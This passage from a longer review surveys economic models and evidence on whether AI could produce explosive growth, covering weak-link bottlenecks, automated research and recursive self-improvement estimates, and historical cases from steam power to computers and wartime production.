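For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In the slower of their two simulations, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

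Growth in the slow simulation rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the fast simulation, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite around 2060. The model can produce this impossible result because it has no limits on land or energy, so the date marks the point at which growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. In a May 2026 talk, Jones used newer numbers for the fast simulation, and growth reached 13% in 2040, less than half the 30% that counts as explosive.

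Removing the weak links takes about 40 years in the fast simulation, which begins with growth at twice the usual American rate. If the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry only in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s. The slow simulation also comes close to exploding. Each extra 1% of output eventually leads to about another 0.95% through research and automation, and growth would accelerate without limit if that figure were above 1%. In the fast simulation it is about 2%. Whether an economy "explodes" in such a model is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades, because a feedback only slightly above the threshold could take centuries to matter.

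The results also depend on whether people will always have to do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. This limit makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow simulation, but it prevents the explosion that would otherwise occur in the fast one.

### When computers can do every task

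In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale University economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) looks at where the transition ends. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. This includes physical work, and he counts the necessary machines and energy as part of the computing. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for output to keep growing, and accessory work, such as crafts or fine dining, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and doing science.

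Restrepo shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people did one of these tasks. Growing computing power would keep expanding everything else, and sooner or later the shortage would become so costly that it paid to move some computers over. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is then:

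Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing. H stays fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Wages stop rising once they reach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Nearly all income eventually goes to the machines' owners, as in most of Trammell and Korinek's models. AI's owners receive little of the income while weak links remain, so they might do best only after those links are gone.

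The result includes no dates, and it requires an enormous amount of computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Those computers would have matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even using the lowest estimate for a brain, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold from its 2023 level, or about 16 doublings, to match 8 billion people. Some of that growth has already happened, but these figures suggest that AI could know how to do every job years before there were enough computers to do them all.

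### Disputes over elasticity, pace and physical work

Critics of weak-link models often start with the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks. *Comment on Barnett 2025* summarises estimates in which about 34% of tasks can be done remotely and AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand. Output rises 300-fold if the elasticity is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5. The estimate of 10 comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when a lot of work moved online quickly. That shows that people can do many tasks from home, but not that more of those tasks can replace work that must be done in person, such as nursing.

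The evidence for a low elasticity is better, though indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many earlier estimates, which average 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and newer studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. And if the elasticity between tasks were one or higher, making a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite, which is hard to believe. But the results change a lot between an elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.5, and the existing estimates don't show which is closer to the true value.

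Others accept the low elasticity but dispute the pace of automation. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

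The pace of automation makes a large difference. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks that people do would take nearly 80 years to fall from 19% to 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2% it would take about 32 years, and at 20% a year less than seven. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. The blogger's main evidence for such fast automation is that AI models can complete increasingly long tasks, as measured by the research group METR. This is good evidence about work done on computers, but extending it to care work and wiring is mostly a prediction. Jones cites driverless cars as a discouraging precedent, since they are still being developed more than 20 years after a well-known race for them in 2005.

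There is also good reason to expect automation to reach the weak links sooner than its past record implies, because scarce tasks command high prices and inventors therefore have the most to gain by working on them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this incentive, since it assumes that new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey would also treat AI systems as digital workers whose number investors can increase, and he doubts that relationships estimated from the past 40 years will still hold after recent advances. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

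Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that machines get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, because those hold back the rest. Machines then collect more data on those tasks, and automation eventually spreads to every task. If the elasticity is high enough, firms may instead concentrate on the tasks machines already do well, and automation can stall. A low elasticity would therefore slow growth at first but make full automation more likely.

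The tasks most likely to remain unautomated for decades are physical or personal. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a confused dementia patient through the night and rewiring a renovated building. Their reasoning draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Human vision and dexterity improved over millions of years of evolution, which never selected for skill at chess. The blogger replies that robots already learn well enough and mostly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training.

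*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the paradox to Restrepo's economy by assuming that at least one bottleneck task is physical. If computing power keeps growing forever, people keep that task only if no amount of computing can do it. This is a very strong assumption, since ordinary human bodies can do the work. If computing power levels off, people keep the task as long as automating it is expensive enough. The price of robots then matters as much as their abilities. A robot that could care for a patient all night would soon remove the bottleneck if it cost $30,000, the price Binder assumes for mass production, but at $3 million most hospitals would keep hiring nurses.

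## Growth models in which AI automates research

Until machines can do nearly all work, adding more of them soon stops helping, so lasting growth depends on new ideas, which any number of factories can use at once. If AI could do the research that produces these ideas, it might speed up growth long before robots could care for patients or rewire buildings.

How much growth would speed up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Researchers tend to find the easy ones first, and nobody can find the same idea twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they train on and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and neither step can deliver the same gain again. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in industries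 from farming to computer chips, where steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort.

### The idea production equation

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = d × R^p / A^b

R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and d is a constant. The exponent p is at most 1, because people doing research at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at p/b times that rate. Bloom's estimate for the United States corresponds to a p/b of 0.32, so research effort growing by 4% a year would support technological growth of about 1.3% a year.

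AI could change this because better technology would itself supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how much research each unit of computing power can do. Research effort is then C × A, where C is computing power. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into Jones's equation, which gives:

growth rate of technology = d × C^p × A^(p−b)

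If p is larger than b, each advance speeds up the next one, even with no added chips or newly hired researchers. If p is smaller than b, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

If p = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months and the third takes nine. Even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.87) years, or a little under eight. The table compares this case with two in which ideas get harder to find more quickly.

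| Technology multiplied by | Years if b = 0.4 | Years if b = 0.6 | Years if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 million | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinity | 7.7 | Never | Never |

The three cases are hard to tell apart when technology has doubled only once or twice, given the usual measurement errors.

### What infinity means here

Researchers call the date at which a model reaches infinity a singularity. It only marks where the model stops working, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Ord isn't sure anybody in the field expects technology to become infinite. Growth may run into limits first, as chips approach the best that silicon can do or developers run out of useful training data. The equation could still be a good guide until it reaches such a limit, and since so much of the growth comes near the end, technology might advance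 enormously in a few years.

Ord also points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies improve their systems one generation at a time. He calls the time it takes to complete the loop once the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rewriting the software around a model might take seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. If each generation takes at least three months and is twice as efficient as the last, the acceleration in the first column of the table ends after ten doublings, or 5.8 years. Technology then grows 16-fold a year until it approaches a ceiling.

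In this model, A measures efficiency, so a very high A means an enormous number of AI researchers about as good as current ones. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Feedback between industries

Progress in other fields may help software research sustain the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Alongside this technological feedback loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

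Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Neither field would accelerate on its own, because each 1% of progress speeds up further progress by less than 1%. But because each field also speeds up the other, a 1% improvement in both speeds up research in each by 1.1%, and growth keeps accelerating. Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for any number of sectors. The technological and economic feedback loops together must be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They call growth explosive whenever its rate keeps rising, so explosive growth in their sense can begin far below 30% a year.

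In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The strongest assumption is full automation of software research, which removes the human tasks that might hold that sector back. The six-year figure doesn't predict when that automation will happen. The result also assumes that recent AI trends continue well outside the conditions that produced them, and that output pays for research without long delays. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so the economic feedback loop probably runs more slowly than the software one. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, so the main unknown is the speed of automation.

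Tadepalli collects published estimates of p/b for software, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. These are much higher than Bloom's 0.32 for the whole American economy, so an explosion in software is more plausible than one that depends on research in general. But the software estimates fall on both sides of 1, and each is very uncertain.

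### Weak links inside research

Research also has weak links. Developing a drug requires choosing a target, designing a molecule, and testing it in cells, animals and people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not Charles Jones), examines how much faster such work would go if AI became extremely good at part of it. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and can shift it towards whatever is holding the work back. His main examples use an elasticity of substitution of one half between research tasks.

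About two thirds of research spending goes to people, and the rest goes to machines, buildings and materials. If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, research would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI could improve only half of that third, because the other half is things like microscopes and laboratories, research would speed up 1.44 times. The gains become much larger if AI also takes over people's tasks, as this table from his formula shows. The table assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

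| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are as productive as now | If 10 times as productive | If infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

A tenfold speed-up requires the AI to take over about half of what human researchers now do, however capable it is. The elasticity comes partly from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical value was about 0.5. That study covered how people in a team combine their work, so the value for people and AI could be different.

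These multiples don't include any feedback from better research to better AI, so they don't rule out an explosion. They also show how much the chances of one depend on the field. In pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, Benjamin Jones expects that a superhuman AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments might keep the gain modest.

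### Whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration

Tadepalli builds similar weak links into a model of AI research and separates two kinds of progress that the basic equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the AI has to cover more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less computing.

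For both, he calculates a return on research, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates put the efficiency return at 1.07, only just above the threshold. At that value, doubling all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%, so even if an "explosion" happened, it might start very gradually.

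In Tadepalli's model, the capability return is 3.45. METR measures AI's progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. That time has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that it couldn't do before. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

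Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading that as a probability, since the inputs come from sparse historical data. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. The share of runs that exploded rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The leading companies don't publish the rate of efficiency progress, so Tadepalli has to infer it partly from the falling prices of publicly available models.

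Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and reach a more cautious conclusion. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least about 15%.

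They compare this with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude's score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI in February 2025, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean about 4% per point.

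The threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but one estimate they list is ten times. If that estimate is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. These figures suggest that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining at the time, but the margin is small enough that one better measurement could reverse that conclusion.

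### The need for chips and experiments

An AI researcher that suggests a thousand new model designs a day still needs chips to test them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10% for the final training of models. If experiments are a weak link, adding AI researchers will mostly lengthen the wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their results were inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves out the computing used for experiments and training, so his 49% could be too high.

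Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much past progress came from such improvements. Automated research could therefore produce designs that a company can't use until it has bought more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so this limit need not stop progress soon, as long as someone keeps paying for that growth.

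### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

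The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the same tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the fall to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

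Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on about a year of data from one company, which could also add chips and staff during that time. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without those additions. A 1.7-fold speed-up is also no more than Benjamin Jones's model allows when machines become ten times as productive and people keep all their present tasks. METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research considerably, but it is consistent with both the explosive models and the bottleneck models.

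### From faster research to income

A single AI company can turn faster research into money fairly directly. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more chips, which help to make the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the leading companies' spending, so the expectation of income can speed up this loop years before the income arrives. But a company whose research runs twice as fast won't necessarily earn twice as much. If its rivals also speed up, AI prices fall and customers get much of the benefit.

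The effect on the whole economy depends on what the new models are good at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from the broad ones that most businesses need. They expect narrow abilities to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a ten-year business plan will work. AI could then make rapid discoveries in mathematics and programming while improving slowly at managing a hospital. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

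Faster research in a few industries also has a limited effect on growth in the whole economy. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year everywhere, and AI then speeds up research tenfold in industries that make up 10% of GDP. Productivity in the whole economy would then grow by 1.9% a year, until Baumol's cost disease reduces the gain. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since weak links limit progress within each field of research and again when the fields combine into an economy. He still thinks smaller accelerations would matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, productivity would double in 27 years instead of 39.

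Most products also depend on physical industry. A research team that designs a better battery in a week still needs a factory, a supply of lithium and a carmaker willing to redesign its cars. AI research has a similar constraint, because a company needs data centre capacity to run extra AI researchers. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

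## How fast past automation raised output and income

Earlier machines also needed new factories, cheaper energy and willing customers before they made whole countries richer, and economic historians have measured how long that took. Most of this research concerns general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which have many uses, keep improving for decades and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since other scholars have extended it to lasers, the internet and the factory system.

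If growth rose after a technology spread, the technology may be the reason, but so may wars or changes in laws and wages during the same years. Comparing industries or regions that adopted the technology at different speeds gives better evidence, because anything that affected all of them equally can't explain the differences in their growth. Even then, the early adopters might have grown faster without the technology.

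### How historians measure a technology's contribution

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses a method known as growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British output per worker. It adds two amounts:

contribution to growth = (share of income going to the equipment's owners × growth of equipment per worker) + (yearly saving from cheaper power, as a share of GDP)

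Between 1870 and 1910, owners of stationary steam engines received about 2.2% of British income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying these figures gives the extra steam power's contribution to growth in output per worker, 0.09 percentage points a year. Over those years, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 after inflation. Britain used 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that saving adds another 0.05 points a year.

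These calculations estimate steam's contribution to the growth that took place. They don't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because mill owners would have built more waterwheels instead. The method also misses gains that spill over to other businesses, for instance when reliable engines let factories cluster in cities. Crafts thinks such spillovers were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards.

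### Steam and textiles in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much of Britain's power as water did until 1830. Before then, steam engines added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Their contribution, including railways, peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after the patent. Revised figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) put the peak at 0.41 points.

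Early steam engines used coal inefficiently. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

A single industry could grow much faster than the whole economy. British mills used roughly eight times as much raw cotton in 1800 as in 1780, growth of about 11% a year, while GDP grew by about 1.2% a year. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers, and farming and most services had hardly changed.

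Workers' incomes could also rise and fall quickly. Machines took over spinning first, which made yarn cheap and left weaving as the bottleneck. A handloom weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 pay was back at 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Historians disagree about how workers as a whole fared. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits grew from about 20% of national income to over 40% by the middle of the 19th century. Wages then grew faster than output, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. Allen argues that the new technology made capital more valuable, and that the owners of capital reinvested their profits until capital was no longer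 so scarce.

With newer data, Crafts finds a smaller gap between growth in output and growth in wages. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and the buying power of wages by 27%. Much of the difference arose because cloth and other British products became cheaper faster than the things workers bought. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 40%, so workers' share of national income stayed at about 60%. Profits still rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

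The owners of machines did well on either account, but the country grew much more slowly than their returns might suggest. Crafts's figures imply that British capital earned roughly 15% a year before depreciation between 1830 and 1860. An investor who reinvested all of that in equipment that never wore out would have doubled their money every five years. The country's capital stock grew by 2.9% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 24 years, presumably because most profits were spent on consumption and on replacing old equipment.

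### Electric motors in American factories

New York and London had power stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, History News Network's account of Paul David's 1990 paper. Around that time, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for driving American factory machinery. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided 78%, as Devine (1983) calculates.

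A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines by belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used them to turn sections of the same shafts. David and Wright explain that it didn't pay to scrap a serviceable factory in order to electrify it more fully. The bigger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order they were used, in a light single-storey building, and could alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants.

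Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. Over the decade it rose by 76%, compared with 22% for the whole private economy, or about 2% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, and firms got more output from their capital in the industries where electric power spread most.

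That comparison between industries is better evidence than the timing alone, but other things had changed too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright think this led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which also raised productivity. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), credits America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones rather than any particular technology.

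### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Robert Solow, who developed the growth model, remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts finds it more puzzling that people expected so much so soon. Computers and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, half of the total. Between 1996 and 2001 they added 1.79 points a year, and total growth reached 2.43% a year.

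Even in its slow early years, computing contributed more to growth than steam ever did. Part of the difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which Crafts estimates adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to the computing figure. Without that adjustment, computing's contribution in the 1970s and 1980s would be only slightly larger than steam's at its peak.

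The surge ended around 2004. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth then slowed in 27 of 32 mostly rich countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

Crafts puts the delay between invention and large gains at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, it was 44 years from the first American commercial machine in 1951 to the surge of 1995, or 24 years from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. The delays may be getting shorter, but three cases with debatable starting dates can't establish a trend.

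Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that productivity statistics also make such delays look worse than they are. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of value a year, then takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Measured output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. But the ten employees have produced perhaps $1 million worth of better procedures and training, which national accounts mostly leave out.

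If the new procedures raise output to $11.5 million, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the uncounted investment. Measured productivity first falls and then rises steeply, in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting this hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have made American TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. That is a large correction to the level of productivity, but even if the whole gap had built up in 20 years, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. If AI follows the same path, productivity figures will be weak for the first few years whether or not a boom is coming.

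### Industrial robots

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that the growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. They compared industries within the same country, so a national boom can't explain the result, though managers may have bought robots for the industries with the best prospects.

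The gains didn't reach everyone. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, after allowing for trade between those markets.

| Technology | Place and years | Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth |
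|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computers and telecommunications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | United States, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |
| Industrial robots | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | 0.36 |

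Even the largest of these contributions is far below growth of 30% a year. But each of these machines did a limited range of tasks, so the table is a better guide to AI that helps people or takes over some of their work than to AI that can do all of it.

### The fastest growth on record

The American economy grew by nearly 19% in 1942, and by 1944 it was about three quarters larger than in 1940. Production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling each year on average. The government promised to buy the output, had car companies convert their plants and halted production of new cars for civilians. It could also draw on idle workers, and unemployment fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to close to 1% by 1944.

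Better technology was not the main reason American output grew during World War II. The economic historian Alexander Field finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948. Output shrank by about 12% in 1946, after military orders stopped.

A government that wanted robots or data centres badly enough could again guarantee to buy them and convert existing factories. AI workers might supply the extra labour that unemployed people supplied during the war. The war is good evidence that physical industry can grow extremely fast for a few years when cost hardly matters. It is much weaker evidence about an AI business, which has to find customers who will pay more than its output costs.

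East Asia grew more slowly, but its growth lasted for decades. South Korea, Taiwan and later China all had long periods of growth near 10% a year, a rate that multiplies output 17-fold in 30 years. The economist Alwyn Young found that most of the growth in four East Asian economies between 1966 and about 1990 came from adding workers, education and capital. In Singapore, the share of the population with jobs rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output in 1960 to about 40%. Young estimated that total factor productivity there grew only 0.2% a year. Chang-Tai Hsieh later estimated that growth from wages and returns on capital instead, and got a figure more than two percentage points higher.

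A country can double the share of its people who work, but only once, whereas it could keep adding AI workers. High investment could also contribute to AI-driven growth, as it did to growth in East Asia. But East Asian firms could also buy machines and methods that richer countries had already perfected, which the leading economies can't do.

Digital products have grown faster than any country. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in late 2022. Meta's social network Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts. The phone game *Pokémon Go* took in about $1 billion in its first seven months, although its daily audience began to shrink within weeks. A product can also create wealth before it earns revenue. Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram in 2012,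 when the app was 18 months old and had 13 employees and no significant income.

These companies could grow so quickly because their customers already had phones, internet connections and a way to pay, which other firms had spent decades and enormous sums building. An AI that sells software has the same advantage, so a single AI business could go from nothing to a billion dollars in less than a year. But few products manage it, and thousands of AI businesses couldn't all repeat the success of *Pokémon Go* at once, because they would be competing for the same hours of people's attention.

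### Slow organisations and new firms

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and they want researchers to find ways to speed up drug testing. They criticise what they call technological determinism, the belief that a superintelligent AI would remove such obstacles by itself, which they find among both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics.

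In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. The history of electrification supports their argument, since factories had motors long before they had layouts that made good use of them.

But a capable enough AI might redesign the factory around itself, which a motor couldn't do. Companies had to teach clerks to use spreadsheets, whereas an AI worker could start with the skills the job requires and receive instructions by email, as a remote contractor does. Its owner could also found a new company, with AI agents doing the accounts, sales and programming from the first day, so there would be no staff to retrain or old procedures to replace.

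Electrification partly supports this reply too. Much of the delay came from factories designed for steam, while a new plant could have unit drive from the start. But the gains for manufacturing as a whole had to wait until firms had built enough new plants. The gains from AI would similarly depend on how fast new firms can take business from old ones, which will vary a great deal. A bookkeeping firm staffed by AI might grow within months because it needs little from its clients except their receipts. A hospital would probably take longer because it needs a licence, insurance and patients who trust it.

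The reply also depends on AI being able to run a business. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Much of running a company is also open-ended, so AI-run firms may spread slowly at first even if AI employees spread fast.

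### Two per cent growth and the longer record

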